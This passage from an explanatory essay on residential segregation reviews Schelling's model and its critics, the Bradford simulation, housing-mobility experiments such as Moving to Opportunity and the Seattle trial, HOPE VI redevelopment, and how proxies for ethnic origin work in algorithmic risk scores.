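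The grid became the most famous. Forsé and Parodi (2019), in *Retour critique sur le modèle de ségrégation urbaine de Schelling*, set out the rules of the 1978 version:

1. Black and white pieces alternate on a chessboard of 64 squares, with the four corners empty. Each piece represents a person, and its neighbours are the pieces on the squares around it, at most eight.
2. The player removes ten black and ten white pieces at random, then puts five pieces of random colour on random empty squares. This leaves 45 pieces and 19 empty squares.
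3. A piece is satisfied if more than a third of its neighbours have its own colour.
4. The player moves dissatisfied pieces to empty squares and checks the others again.
5. The game ends when every piece is satisfied.

Each move affects the other pieces. Suppose a black piece has five neighbours, two of them black. That 40 percent share is enough for it to stay. If one of the black neighbours moves away and its square stays empty, the share falls to one in four, or 25 percent, and the piece moves too. Its move lowers the black share around its remaining black neighbour and raises it wherever the piece settles. The game usually ends with separate blocks of black and white pieces, although each piece needs only a modest share of its own colour to stay.

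Schelling's main interest was racial segregation, but he left organised discrimination and the economic forces that separate rich from poor out of his model. Ubarevičienė and colleagues quote his reason, that these "are very different mechanisms and have to be separately understood". He isolated individual choice to see what it could do alone. But Forsé and Parodi read him as believing that this kind of hidden mechanism, which he compared to an "unseen hand", was the primary source of segregation. His papers therefore gave later readers some encouragement to treat the model as an explanation.

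James Sakoda developed a similar model before Schelling, in a doctoral thesis submitted in 1949, but few people then had the equipment or skills to run it. Schelling did not know of Sakoda's model, and Schelling's papers attracted little attention until cheap computing arrived about 25 years later. Other authors have since cited them more than 8,000 times.

### How tolerant the pieces are

The result of Schelling's checkerboard model is surprising only if the pieces are tolerant, and Forsé and Parodi show that they are less tolerant than the one-third rule suggests. The rule requires more than a third of a piece's neighbours to share its colour, but neighbours come in whole numbers. A piece with three neighbours therefore needs two of its own colour, because one would be exactly a third. A piece with four or five neighbours also needs two, and one with six needs three. Pieces have 4.7 neighbours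 on average, and across Forsé and Parodi's simulations the share actually required was about 50 percent.

Forsé and Parodi scattered pieces at random on 200 million boards, and none met the one-third rule for every piece. They measured each board's segregation on a scale from 0 for perfect mixing to 1 for complete separation. Random boards scored around 0.15, and boards at the end of Schelling's game averaged 0.57. When the researchers lowered the threshold until the rule actually required about a third, segregation ended at about 0.25 from a random start and 0.13 from Schelling's near-alternating one. They consider this the level that chance alone would produce. Across all thresholds, segregation rose almost in a straight line with intolerance, with no sudden jump.

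Schelling's rule that satisfied pieces never move also favours uniform blocks. Real households also move for a job, a baby or a larger home, and some of those moves would break up a uniform area. Forsé and Parodi criticise this rule by comparing Schelling to a cook who stirs pancake batter without touching the lumps and is then surprised that they have grown.

Their conclusion that there is no "Schelling effect" goes somewhat too far. They describe the pieces as satisfied only in the majority, but a piece with five neighbours needs only two of its own colour, which is a minority. Schelling's alternating board, before any pieces are removed, also satisfies every piece and is thoroughly mixed. Such boards are extremely rare, however, and a small disturbance can start a chain of moves away from them. The game therefore shows that a mixed arrangement can be fragile when everyone wants about half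 of their neighbours to be like themselves, but not that large ghettos grow from nearly harmless preferences.

### From the board to the city

People who use the game to explain a real city make an argument like this:

- Households that want some neighbours of their own group, and move when they have too few, can produce segregation.
- Residents of this city have such preferences.
- They act on these preferences when they choose a home.
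- The city is segregated.
- Therefore, the residents' preferences caused the segregation.

Schelling's game supports the claim that tolerant households can produce segregation, with a reservation about how tolerant they are. Claims about actual residents need evidence from surveys and records of moves. Ubarevičienė and colleagues found about 1,100 publications on residential segregation that cite Schelling, and examined 60 influential ones that used real population data. Some followed households from one neighbourhood to another. Others surveyed people on whether they wanted to leave their neighbourhood, or which mix of neighbours they would choose in an imaginary one.

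Most of the 60 studies found that people tend to prefer neighbours from their own group. Several found this preference to be weaker among minorities than in the majority, so attributing segregation simply to minorities' wish to live among themselves is misleading. Members of a minority may also avoid an area because they expect hostility there, and a survey that asks only about the preferred mix of neighbours would record this as a preference.

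People often do not or cannot act on what they want. In a British study that Ubarevičienė and colleagues cite, only 55 percent of those who both wanted and expected to move did so within a year. Studies of actual moves, in turn, often cannot show why people moved. A Black family that moves to a mainly Black district may have preferred it, been unable to afford another or been refused elsewhere. Ubarevičienė and colleagues conclude that many studies do not separate preferences from these other causes, and that nobody has tested Schelling's full model on real population data. A full test would trace how the same people's stated preferences lead to their moves, and how those moves produce the pattern across the city.

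Even if every claim about the residents were true, the conclusion would not follow, because different causes can produce the same pattern. In a hypothetical city, groups A and B are equally large, and the two districts, East and West, have the same number of homes. Seventy percent of group A and 30 percent of group B live in East, so the dissimilarity index, D, is ½ × (0.40 + 0.40) = 0.40. Any of the following could have produced this pattern.

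| Possible cause | What would reduce segregation |
|---|---|
| Households moved to have more neighbours of their own group | A change in preferences |
| 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B could afford only East | Cheaper homes in West, or higher incomes in group A |
| Landlords in West turned away many applicants from group A | Enforcement of the law against discrimination |

A simulation of any of these histories would reproduce the city's map exactly. To choose between them, researchers would need other evidence, such as rents, incomes and how landlords treat applicants who differ only in origin. Several causes can also act together. If landlords in West turn group A families away for years, they may come to prefer East because their relatives, shops and places of worship are there.

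### Bradford on a computer

After riots in 2001, British government reports described Asian and white British residents as leading "parallel lives", a phrase close to the Danish "parallel societies". Zuccotti and colleagues asked which rules for moving house could produce Bradford's actual pattern of segregation. They simulated about 32,000 people, a tenth of the population covered, with the same mix of ethnic groups and occupational classes as in the 2011 census, and placed them in the city's 306 small census areas.

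Each simulated person calculates how well an area suits them:

suitability = E × (share of own ethnic group − T) + S × (share of own class − T) + a random number

T is the share of similar neighbours the person wants, which averages 0.3. E and S are weights for ethnic and class similarity, and the random number represents all other factors, such as schools or parks. If the result is negative, the person compares the area with one alternative and chooses the better of the two.

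Suppose an Asian office worker with T = 0.3 lives in an area where 20 percent of residents are Asian and 45 percent share the worker's class. With E = 8 and S = 0, only ethnicity counts, and the result before the random number is 8 × (−0.1) = −0.8, so the worker will often look elsewhere. With S = 12, the class term adds 12 × 0.15 = 1.8, which raises the total to 1.0, so the worker will probably stay.

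Zuccotti and colleagues simulated Bradford, starting with the same ethnic mix in every area. When ethnicity was the only factor in residents' preferences, some settings produced far more segregation than the real city has, with almost all Asians living in entirely Asian districts. But giving ethnicity more weight could reduce segregation. Asians then gathered in areas where they made up 20 to 30 percent of residents and stayed there, because fewer random moves pushed areas past the point at which white residents left.

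The researchers came closest to the real pattern with E = 8, S = 12 and a rule that people could move only to homes matching their class. In that simulation, two people from the same area had a 71 percent chance of belonging to the same ethnic group, compared with nearly 73 percent in the census. People who care about class as well as ethnicity accept more neighbours from other ethnic groups, which keeps the districts from separating completely.

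With E and S both at 8 and no housing rule, the simulation also came close to the real ethnic pattern, so the team could not choose between the two explanations from the ethnic map alone. They rejected this second version because it separated the classes much more than the census showed. Checking a simulation against a second pattern can rule out some explanations, which is an advantage over a chessboard. But the team searched for settings that fitted Bradford, so a good fit was partly the result of the search.

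The model leaves out housing discrimination, family ties, and migration to and from the city. Any effect of discrimination on where people actually live would have to appear in the simulation as something else, such as a stronger preference. The simulation supports Zuccotti and colleagues' modest claim that segregation need not reflect prejudice or a wish to live apart, but officials cannot use it to determine how much of Bradford's segregation came from preference and how much from discrimination by landlords and estate agents.

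### Individualistic bias

Individualistic bias is the habit of explaining a social pattern by individual choices while leaving out laws, markets and institutions. A modeller can leave them out for good reasons, as Schelling did. The bias appears when someone concludes that rents or lending rules do not matter because the simulation produced segregation without them.

Cottineau-Mugadza (2025), in *Economic inequality and economic segregation*, searched more than 20,000 references in five languages and reviewed 80 articles on the link between economic inequality and the separation of rich and poor. Of the 32 that addressed it most directly, 23 concluded that greater inequality leads to greater segregation, 20 of them from data and three from theoretical models or simulations. Two empirical studies found the opposite. The housing market was the most frequently mentioned link between the two.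 When incomes diverge, wealthy households can outbid others for homes near good schools and well-paid jobs.

Segregation can also increase inequality later. Children in poor areas may attend schools with fewer resources and earn less as adults, which limits where they can afford to live. Cottineau-Mugadza found that research mostly traces the effect of inequality on segregation through housing, and the slower effect of segregation on inequality through schools and work.

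These are counts of conclusions, and the studies used such different measures that their results are hard to compare. The studies concern income rather than ethnicity, and the United States and the Nordic countries are over-represented. Still, the findings matter for ethnic segregation wherever one ethnic group is poorer than another. In the invented city with East and West, income differences alone produced a dissimilarity index of 0.40 between groups that had no preference about each other.

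A government therefore looks for remedies among the causes its model contains. If the model includes only preferences, the government can try to persuade people to live elsewhere, select tenants by origin or income, or help some families to leave, as the American Moving to Opportunity experiment did. It cannot learn from that model whether a rent subsidy, new homes in expensive districts or inspections of letting agencies would work better. Helping individual families may still be worthwhile for them, but critics object that it leaves in place the conditions that separated people.

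Research on segregation can consider residents' preferences without treating them as the main cause. Liao and colleagues included preferences in their simulation, found that they explained little, and recommended better transport. Leaving preferences out can also be a mistake, because a study of only rents and laws would not reveal that white residents were leaving because Black families had moved in.

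### Preferences before the Supreme Court

Evidence about neighbourhood preferences reached the US Supreme Court in *Freeman v. Pitts* (1992). A federal court had supervised the desegregation of schools in DeKalb County, Georgia, since 1969, when 5.6 percent of the county's pupils were Black. By 1986, 47 percent were Black, and half of the Black pupils attended schools that were more than 90 percent Black. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the lower court could give up control over some parts of the school system, such as pupil assignment, before the county had met its duties in all the others, such as teacher assignment.

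The geographer W.A.V. Clark gave evidence on where people prefer to live. In the Supreme Court's main opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy mentioned evidence that white residents preferred a neighbourhood that was 80 percent white and 20 percent Black, while Black residents preferred an even split. No neighbourhood can match both preferences. One that is 35 percent Black, for example, has too many Black residents for the average white household and too few for the average Black one. If people move accordingly, white households leave and Black households arrive, and each move makes the mix less stable. Schelling's model describes the same mechanism, but with a one-third rule instead of surveyed preferences.

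Kennedy reasoned that segregation raises no constitutional issue when it returns through private choices rather than state action, and that courts cannot practically counteract such large population shifts. Without dissent, the Court allowed supervision to end in stages and sent the case back to the lower courts.

The Court made limited use of Clark's kind of evidence, to explain why stable mixed neighbourhoods were unlikely to emerge. The rule that a court may withdraw in stages does not depend on it. The trial court's finding that population change, not the school system, had caused the imbalance mattered more. That finding drew on figures for the large movement of Black families into the south of the county and white families out of it.

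Those figures show that people moved, but not why. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justices John Paul Stevens and Sandra Day O'Connor, agreed with sending the case back but raised much the same objection, arguing that the county had to prove that its own policies had not contributed to the moves. A school board can influence where families settle, for example by where it builds schools and which pupils it sends to them, so its decisions may have affected some apparently private choices. Earlier policy may also have shaped the preferences themselves. The Federal Housing Administration had excluded Black neighbourhoods from its insurance since the 1930s, and people who expressed a preference in the 1980s had grown up in cities with that history.

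Ubarevičienė and colleagues quote a 1992 article in which Clark himself cautioned that a study of preferences could not answer every question about separation in the city, but said that preferences clearly played a part in creating and maintaining it. Most of the 60 empirical studies they examined would support his view.

### Thought experiments and richer models

Even an unrealistic simulation can be useful as a thought experiment that shows what would follow if people behaved in a certain way. In *Ethnic preferences and residential segregation*, a comment on the work of the sociologist Mark Fossett, van de Rijt defends simulation on these grounds. Fossett found that segregation can arise without institutional discrimination. Van de Rijt adds that under some conditions discrimination is not enough to produce segregation, and that the majority's preference for its own group generally has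 more effect than the minority's.

The defence works for claims about what is possible. A single simulation that produces segregation without discrimination refutes the claim that segregation always proves discrimination. But it doesn't show what caused segregation in a particular place, so it is no evidence that American or British landlords did not discriminate.

Models newer than Schelling's also include more factors. Fossett's simulations include income, status and housing quality. In these, high-status members of the majority can afford the best areas, which become ethnically uniform, while poorer minorities end up in areas that are more mixed but poor. In a model by the sociologist Elizabeth Bruch, Black and white households respond to both the racial mix and the wealth of a neighbourhood. When incomes vary enough within each group, a wider income gap between the groups makes poorer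 Black households more likely to move to a racially uniform area and richer ones less likely to. Clark and Bo Malmberg have since studied how prices and preferences interact in Sweden, where ethnic concentration lowers house prices. The lower prices attract people on low incomes from every background, which works against complete separation.

A modeller could add letting rules in the same way. Landlords in a simulated Danish city could give working applicants priority on some estates, as the flexible-letting rule requires. The modeller could then see whether segregation fell across the city or only on those estates. Zuccotti and colleagues published their program and data partly so that others could try out policies. Such experiments would at least require officials to write down how they expect a rule to work.

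Each preference, price or rule added to make a model more realistic gives the modeller another number to adjust, and with enough of them many different histories will fit the same map. Agents drawn from census data, sometimes called synthetic populations, do not solve this problem, because a census records where people live but not why they moved there. A harder test of the Bradford model would be to start from the real city of 2011 instead of an imaginary mixed one, leave the settings unchanged and compare the simulated city of 2021 with that year's census.

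## Estimating the effect of a neighbourhood on its residents

A neighbourhood effect is the difference that living in one area rather than another makes to a person's health, schooling or income, with everything else about the person held equal. The Rotterdam permits and the Danish redevelopment plans both assume that a concentration of poor residents is itself harmful. If it is not, moving a family from a poor estate to a richer district changes the statistics of both places without making the family better off.

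Comparing average outcomes between neighbourhoods cannot show how much a neighbourhood affects its residents. People on low incomes live where rents are low, so poor areas would have worse average outcomes even if the areas themselves made no difference. In an invented city, people who grew up in Hillside earn an average of $32,000 a year at age 30, and people who grew up in Dockside earn $24,000. Suppose the Dockside children would have earned $26,000 if they had grown up in Hillside. The neighbourhood effect for them is $2,000, and the other $6,000 of the gap comes from differences between the families. Researchers cannot observe the $26,000, because these children grew up in Dockside.

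An analyst can compare families with the same income and education, but registers leave out a great deal. Parents who move out of Dockside on their own may be unusually determined, or have a relative who lends them a deposit, and their children might have done well anywhere. Researchers call this selection.

Random assignment solves the problem that families who move may already differ from those who stay. Suppose 200 Dockside families want to move and the city draws lots to give 100 of them a rent voucher. The draw takes no account of income, health or determination, so winners and losers are alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Some chance differences remain, but they shrink as the number of families grows. If the winners' children later earn $25,000 on average and the losers' children $24,000, the voucher offer raised average earnings by $1,000. If only half of the winners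 moved, and the offer did nothing for the rest, the children who moved gained $2,000 on average.

### Moving to Opportunity

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran a lottery of this kind, called Moving to Opportunity, between 1994 and 1998 in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. The experiment enrolled 4,604 low-income families with children, all living in public or subsidised housing in census tracts (areas of a few thousand people) where at least 40 percent of residents were poor. A voucher covered the gap between a private rent and 30 percent of the family's income, up to a local limit.

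In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) compared the three groups that HUD had formed by lottery. The table gives their figures for children who were under 13 when the lottery was held.

| Group | Offer | Share who used it | Poverty rate where the children lived until 18 | Income gain in their mid-twenties, if the family used the voucher |
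|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Voucher restricted for the first year to tracts with under 10% poverty, plus counselling | 48% | 22 points below control group | $3,477 a year |
| Section 8 (ordinary voucher) | Voucher for any area | 66% | 12 points below control group | $1,723 a year |
| Control | No voucher, but access to public housing | – | 41% | – |

Early studies, including *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families* (Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues, 2013), found that adults who moved to less poor areas had better physical and mental health and that their families were safer. But neither the adults nor the older children earned more or were more likely to have a job. Some researchers concluded that neighbourhoods matter little for economic success.

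Chetty, Hendren and Katz linked the families to federal tax returns up to 2012, when more of the younger children had reached working age. Moving with the experimental voucher raised children's later income by $3,477, or 31 percent of the control group's average of $11,270. The offer of the voucher also raised the share attending college between 18 and 20 from 16.5 to 19 percent. The ordinary voucher reduced the poverty rate around the children by about half as much as the experimental one, and the income gain was also half as large, as one would expect if the neighbourhood itself was responsible.

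The estimates for children who were 13 to 18 at the draw are slightly negative, though mostly too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Adults who moved earned an estimated $734 less, but the margin of error includes gains of up to 12 percent. The researchers suggest that a child who moves to a very different area loses friends and familiar surroundings, while each further year there brings some benefit. Unlike a child of eight, a child of fifteen may not have enough years left to make up for the disruption. The experiment cannot prove this explanation, because every child who moved younger also spent longer in the new place, but it does show that vouchers of this type help younger children more.

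Splitting a sample by age after an experiment can produce flukes. Among twenty subgroups in which a programme had no effect, one will on average pass the usual test of statistical significance. Chetty, Hendren and Katz dealt with this problem well. They took their hypothesis about age from a separate study of more than five million families that had moved, and they tested whether chance could explain the gains for young children after allowing for all the subgroups that researchers had examined. The probability of gains that large arising by chance was below 1 percent. The estimated effect on young children's earnings was also positive in all five cities, for boys and girls, and for white, Black and Hispanic children.

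The new finding is consistent with the old ones. When the same researchers used data only up to 2008 and did not split the results by age, they also found no effect on children's economic outcomes. In 2025, computational scientists writing about "data-driven new essentialism" used the experiment to argue that changing a person's surroundings is not enough for social mobility. They reported little effect on employment, income or education and cited studies published between 2008 and 2012. Their account is right for the adults but out of date for the young children, whose results are the strongest evidence that a neighbourhood can affect earnings.

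### The Opportunity Atlas

Data from a few thousand families in five cities are not enough to show a housing office which streets are good places for children. The Opportunity Atlas, a public map that Raj Chetty and other researchers released in 2018, gives an estimate for nearly every census tract in the United States.

The researchers linked census records to anonymised tax returns. A parent's return lists the children who depend on it, which gives the family's income and address. Years later the children file returns of their own. The researchers converted both incomes into percentile ranks, so that 50 is the middle of the national distribution. For each tract they then estimated how the children's rank varied with their parents' rank. In a simplified, invented tract the result might be

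child's rank = 32 + 0.36 × parents' rank

For parents at the 25th percentile, the line predicts a rank of 32 + 9 = 41. A tract with the same slope and a constant of 24 would have a predicted rank of 33. Fitting a line uses data from all the families in a tract, though only a handful may be at exactly the 25th percentile. Children who moved count towards each tract in proportion to the time they spent there.

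A tract's score does not by itself measure the neighbourhood's effect on its residents, because low-income families in different tracts may differ in savings, education or health, and the comparison holds only income equal. The scores are also old. The Seattle map used in *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) shows the incomes at age 35 of people born between 1978 and 1983, who grew up largely in the 1980s and 1990s, and a district may have changed a great deal since then.

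Because census forms ask about race, researchers could also compare Black and white children from the same tract. Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren, Maggie Jones and Sonya Porter found that, in 99 percent of tracts, Black boys grew up to have lower incomes than white boys whose parents had earned the same. Black and white women whose parents had equal incomes had almost the same individual earnings. Differences between neighbourhoods therefore cannot explain most of the gap between the men. A single score per tract would also mislead a Black family with sons, since a tract's children can do well on average while its Black boys do much worse than their white neighbours.

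### The Seattle trial

Most American families with a housing voucher live in areas where poor children have done badly, although many could find similar rents nearby in areas where poor children have done better. They may prefer to stay near relatives, work or people like themselves, or they may be unable to find a landlord in the better areas who will take them. Schelling's chessboard model cannot distinguish these explanations, but researchers can test them by removing the obstacles for some families and checking whether they still stay.

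Bergman and colleagues ran an experiment with the Seattle and King County housing authorities and 712 families who had a child under 15. They classed a tract as "high-opportunity" if it was in roughly the top third of the area for upward mobility. In the first phase, from April 2018 to April 2019, a lottery gave each family an even chance of extra help. Every family received the same kind of voucher, worth $1,540 a month on average, and could use it anywhere in the two authorities' area.

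Staff called navigators provided the extra help. They spent about six hours with each family, showed them where the high-opportunity areas were, helped them explain a poor credit record and approached landlords on their behalf. Some families also received money for deposits and application fees. The programme cost $2,670 per family, not counting the higher rents that the vouchers then covered.

In the control group, 15.4 percent of families rented a home in a high-opportunity area, compared with 53.2 percent in the group with navigators. Three years later, 22.4 percent of the control group and 58.6 percent of the navigator group lived in such areas, so most of the difference lasted. Families in the navigator group were also more often very satisfied with their new neighbourhood.

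A second phase tested which part of the help mattered. Compared with a new control group, information and money alone raised the share of families moving to high-opportunity areas by 8.9 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. A reduced version of the navigators' service raised it by 13.8 points, and the full service by 40.8. In interviews, families said that earlier failed searches had convinced them a move was not feasible, and that the navigators' support had changed their minds.

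The trial is good evidence against inferring preferences from addresses. Only 15 percent of the control group settled in high-opportunity areas, but 53 percent of similar families did so with help searching. The control group's addresses therefore did not show that the other 85 percent did not want to live in those areas. The 47 percent of assisted families who did not settle there may have preferred to live elsewhere, or may have failed to find a home even with help. The result applies to families with young children who had already applied for a voucher, and may not apply to tenants who never asked to move.

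The trial has not yet shown what happens to the children. Bergman and colleagues predict that a child who moves at birth and stays will earn $212,000 (8.3 percent) more over a lifetime. They calculated this from past differences between tracts, assuming those differences will stay the same as voucher holders arrive.

### Federal money for moves in 2026

Congress funded a larger test in 2019 and 2020, with $40 million for services and up to $10 million for new vouchers (HUD, *Rapid Cycle Evaluation Report*). The trial, called the Community Choice Demonstration, offers families help with moving in eight places, including Cleveland, Los Angeles and New York. HUD plans for about 9,400 families to take part by October 2028 (HUD, *Community Choice Demonstration* page). In the first year, more than five times as many families moved to higher-opportunity areas with the services as without them, though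 the numbers were small, according to PRRAC (2025), a civil rights policy organisation.

HUD has since announced that enrolment and data collection for the research would end on 30 June 2026 instead of in April 2028, while services would continue until October 2028, according to the Metropolitan Council, the regional government for Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Yet under a 2026 HUD notice summarised in PRIA's *HUD Wants Input on Surveying Community Housing Choice Program*, staff at the eight sites would still fill in data forms, so it is unclear how much of the evaluation will go ahead. HUD had planned reports for 2026 and 2028 and a final one in 2031. A shorter enrolment period means fewer families, which makes any effect on children harder to detect.

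The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *FY27 Budget Chart for Selected Federal Housing Programs* (NLIHC, 2026) lists zero funding for housing mobility services in the final 2026 budget, the president's request for 2027 and the House of Representatives' bill. The vouchers themselves and related costs received $38.4 billion in 2026. According to Johnson's *Appropriations Chair Collins Releases FY27 HUD Spending Bill Ahead of Thanksgiving Recess* (2026), the Senate's bill came out shortly before Thanksgiving, and Congress has until 11 December to extend funding and avoid a partial government shutdown.

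The Seattle results suggest that saving money by not providing the full service is a mistake. At $2,670 per family, the service would cost $267 million for 100,000 families, or 0.7 percent of the 2026 voucher budget, not counting any increase in rents. Without it, the government still pays for the vouchers, and most families use them in low-opportunity areas.

### Moving people or investing in places

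The critics of 2025 also argue that, whatever its results for adults, Moving to Opportunity offered a few people an escape and left housing costs, the racial wealth gap and the poor areas themselves as they were. They see it as an example of individualistic bias in policy.

Much of this objection is true. The experiment moved at most a few thousand families and was never meant to improve the projects they left. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger programme might also work less well, because the arrival of many voucher holders could change the areas they move to. In Seattle, 118 families spread over 46 tracts, too few to change any tract noticeably. But the objection does not justify refusing a family help to move while it waits for its neighbourhood to improve, since a child who is eight now will be an adult before most housing market reforms take effect.

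Some of the same researchers have studied whether a government can improve a neighbourhood instead. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, examined HOPE VI, a federal programme that demolished 262 run-down public housing projects between 1993 and 2010 and replaced them with a mix of public, subsidised and market-rate homes. It cost $17 billion in public and private money.

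HUD did not choose the projects by lottery. The researchers therefore matched each redeveloped project with five that had no grant but were similar in residents' incomes, racial composition and number of residents, and compared how the two groups changed. This comparison is valid if both groups would have changed in the same way without the programme. Residents' incomes in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. In addition, 43 percent of applicants never received a grant, and a comparison with rejected applicants gave similar results. These checks make the assumption plausible, though less secure than it would be with a lottery.

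Average household income among adults in the redeveloped neighbourhoods rose by 45 percent compared with the matched ones, but the incomes of adults who had lived there before did not change. The whole increase came from new residents with higher incomes. The same problem makes a shorter Danish list poor evidence of better lives.

The place itself seems to have improved for children. Those who moved into the new public housing earned 16 percent more at about age 30 than children in the matched projects, and the boys were 20 percent less likely to be in prison or jail. Some of the new sites checked applicants' credit and criminal records, so their tenants may have been better off from the start. The researchers therefore compared siblings, who share the same parents. If a family moves in when its children are 8 and 14, the younger spends ten years there before turning 18 and the older spends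 four. The advantage of extra years was greater in the redeveloped projects than in the others, and each year added about 2.8 percent to a child's later household income.

Children gained nothing from the redevelopment of public housing where peers of the same age, sex and race in the surrounding area had the lowest incomes, and gained most where those peers were better off. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues conclude that the old projects had been cut off from the streets around them and that redevelopment led to more contact with neighbours. According to slides from Opportunity Insights (2026), Chetty's research group at Harvard, 49 percent of public housing residents' Facebook friends had high incomes at redeveloped sites, compared with 37 percent at comparable sites. Since the average low-income neighbourhood is about as isolated as these projects were, the researchers believe that better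 transport, safer streets or shared activities could also help elsewhere, though they have not tested these measures.

This is a serious reply to the claim that such research only helps individuals to leave, but it is less reassuring about who benefits when a government invests in a place. By 2014 only 27.6 percent of the original households had returned to their redeveloped project. Some would have left anyway, since most stays in public housing last less than five years, but many sites had fewer public homes than before and stricter rules for getting one. The 262 projects had housed about 355,000 people at a time, so the programme uprooted far more people than Moving to Opportunity, a voucher experiment whose families had volunteered. Earlier studies found that children displaced by the demolitions also did better in the long run, because they moved to better areas. These findings support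 helping people to move, but not forcing them to, as Danish landlords do.

Redevelopment and housing vouchers can both pay for themselves, according to their supporters' figures. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues compare the public cost of $168,200 per redeveloped home with a gain of $218,800 in the lifetime earnings of children who lived there in the first ten years. They note that a full account would also include the friendships and homes people lost and the reduction in the housing supply. Chetty, Hendren and Katz estimated that, if their gains lasted, children who moved young would pay enough extra tax to cover the added cost of the experimental voucher.

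Critics who prefer redistributing money to moving people or rebuilding their homes can still ask how either policy compares with giving families the cash. A lecture by Opportunity Insights (2018) describes a cash grant of equal value as the useful benchmark for housing policies, but neither Moving to Opportunity nor the Seattle trial had a group that received one.

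## Leaving ethnic origin out of the data

Researchers could compare Black and white boys from the same American tract because the census asks about race. Many European governments do not ask, and others hold data on origin but keep them out of their models, as the Dutch did in version 3.0 of the Leefbaarometer. Officials hope that a model without an ethnic category will not treat people according to their origin, but other data in the model can still reveal it.

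### Proxies

A proxy is a variable that stands in for another because the two are correlated. In a segregated city, a postcode is a proxy for ethnic origin. A single proxy may be weak, but a model can combine several. The table describes an invented city of 10,000 households, 2,000 of which belong to an ethnic minority. The city's files do not record which ones.

| What the city knows about a household | Households | From the minority | Share |
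|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Low income | 3,000 | 1,050 | 35% |
| Eastern postcode | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Five or more people | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |
| All three of these | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| None of these | 4,800 | 336 | 7% |

Suppose a program learns a risk score from old benefit files and gives the highest scores to the 300 households with all three features, so inspectors check them. These include 255 of the 2,000 minority households (12.8 percent) and 45 of the 8,000 others (0.6 percent). A minority household is about 23 times as likely to be checked as another household, although the data had no column for ethnic origin and nobody at the city intended this.

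Of the 300 households, 45 do not belong to the minority, and the other 255 make up only 13 percent of it. Proxies can therefore be poor at identifying individuals and still shift a burden from one group to another.

It makes more sense to ask whether a variable matters for the decision in itself than to delete every proxy for ethnic origin. Income correlates with origin in most cities, but a benefit office needs to know it, and a city that removed all such variables would have little data left for finding poor families. A postcode in a fraud score, however, mostly stands in for something else.

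Companies also build proxies on purpose. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, describe an advertising feature that Facebook called "ethnic affinity". Facebook inferred this affinity from the pages and posts its American users engaged with, without asking them about their race. The news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers could use the feature to hide housing adverts from Black, Asian and Hispanic users, which is illegal. Facebook withdrew the feature, but researchers later showed that advertisers could still discriminate by other means.

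### Three choices

A government that does not want its models to use ethnic origin can choose not to collect the data. It can also collect the data for other purposes, such as a census, and keep them out of the model. It can still use them afterwards to check the model's results, as Amsterdam did with a model for welfare applications.

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 minority files and 300 of the 8,000 other files in the invented city contain errors. Inspectors find errors in 51 of the 255 minority files they open and in 9 of the 45 others, which is 20 percent in both groups. By that measure, the score works equally well for both groups. It also helps inspectors find more errors, since 300 files picked at random would have contained about 12 errors instead of 60.

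Among the households whose files were correct, inspectors opened 204 of the 1,900 minority files (10.7 percent) but only 36 of the 7,700 others (0.5 percent). Whether finding more errors justifies this difference is a political question, and officials cannot ask it if they don't know which households belong to the minority.

The best-known check of this kind came from outside government. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, produced more false positives for Black defendants than for white ones, although race is not one of its inputs. The journalists took each defendant's race from sheriff's office records in Broward County, Florida. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) reports that one of the journalists did not know how the county had classified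 people. Police records may contain a person's own answer, an entry copied from another agency or an officer's impression. A check that relies on such categories shares their faults, but it is still more informative than no check.

### Whether to collect the data

The main argument for collecting ethnic data is that nobody can show discrimination without them. A family that a landlord turns away cannot know whether its name was the reason. A pattern appears only when someone sorts many applications by ethnic origin. The Danish tenants who accused their landlord of choosing stairwells with many "non-Western" residents needed this kind of evidence.

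Opponents fear misuse, since a register set up by a well-meaning government passes to its successors. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. Benthall and Haynes similarly argue that racial labels in machine learning can be used for racist purposes even if they were collected to fight racism.

Another objection is that recording a category encourages essentialism, the belief that the category is fixed and innate. Racial labels in American data are not fixed. Until 1960 census interviewers decided people's race, and since 2000 people have been able to tick more than one box. Some research has found that Americans' recorded race can change after they lose a job or go to prison, though other researchers attribute this to measurement error. If the finding is right, race in a dataset is partly a result of the disadvantage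 that analysts use it to explain.

The danger of misuse is greatest with a permanent register that records the ethnic origin of every named person, and much smaller with an anonymous survey in which people state their own. Such a survey can reveal discrimination in hiring or housing, but it cannot show whether a particular city's risk score discriminates unless someone links the answers to the score's results. A government therefore has to decide which of its models could do enough harm to justify linking the data.

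### France: neighbourhoods chosen by income

The French constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down a provision that would have made it easier to collect ethnic data. It held that diversity studies may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Official surveys can therefore ask where people's parents were born, but French population records contain no ethnic category.

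Since a law of 2014, France has chosen the neighbourhoods that receive extra public support by income alone. Officials look for clusters of 200-metre grid squares in towns of at least 10,000 people. A cluster qualifies if it has at least 1,000 residents and a median income below a threshold. Outside the Paris area, the threshold in mainland France is

0.6 × (0.7 × national median income + 0.3 × median income in the town)

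Income here means household income adjusted for household size. If the national median is €22,000 and the town's is €20,000, the threshold is 0.6 × (0.7 × 22,000 + 0.3 × 20,000) = €12,840. For Paris, the two weights are reversed because incomes and prices there are higher.

Immigrants and their children are more likely than other residents to be poor and live in social housing, so the income rule selects many places where they live. In this case, using income as a proxy for origin benefits them. The rule also avoids the circularity of the Danish and old Dutch categories, and a neighbourhood cannot lose its status because its residents' origins change.

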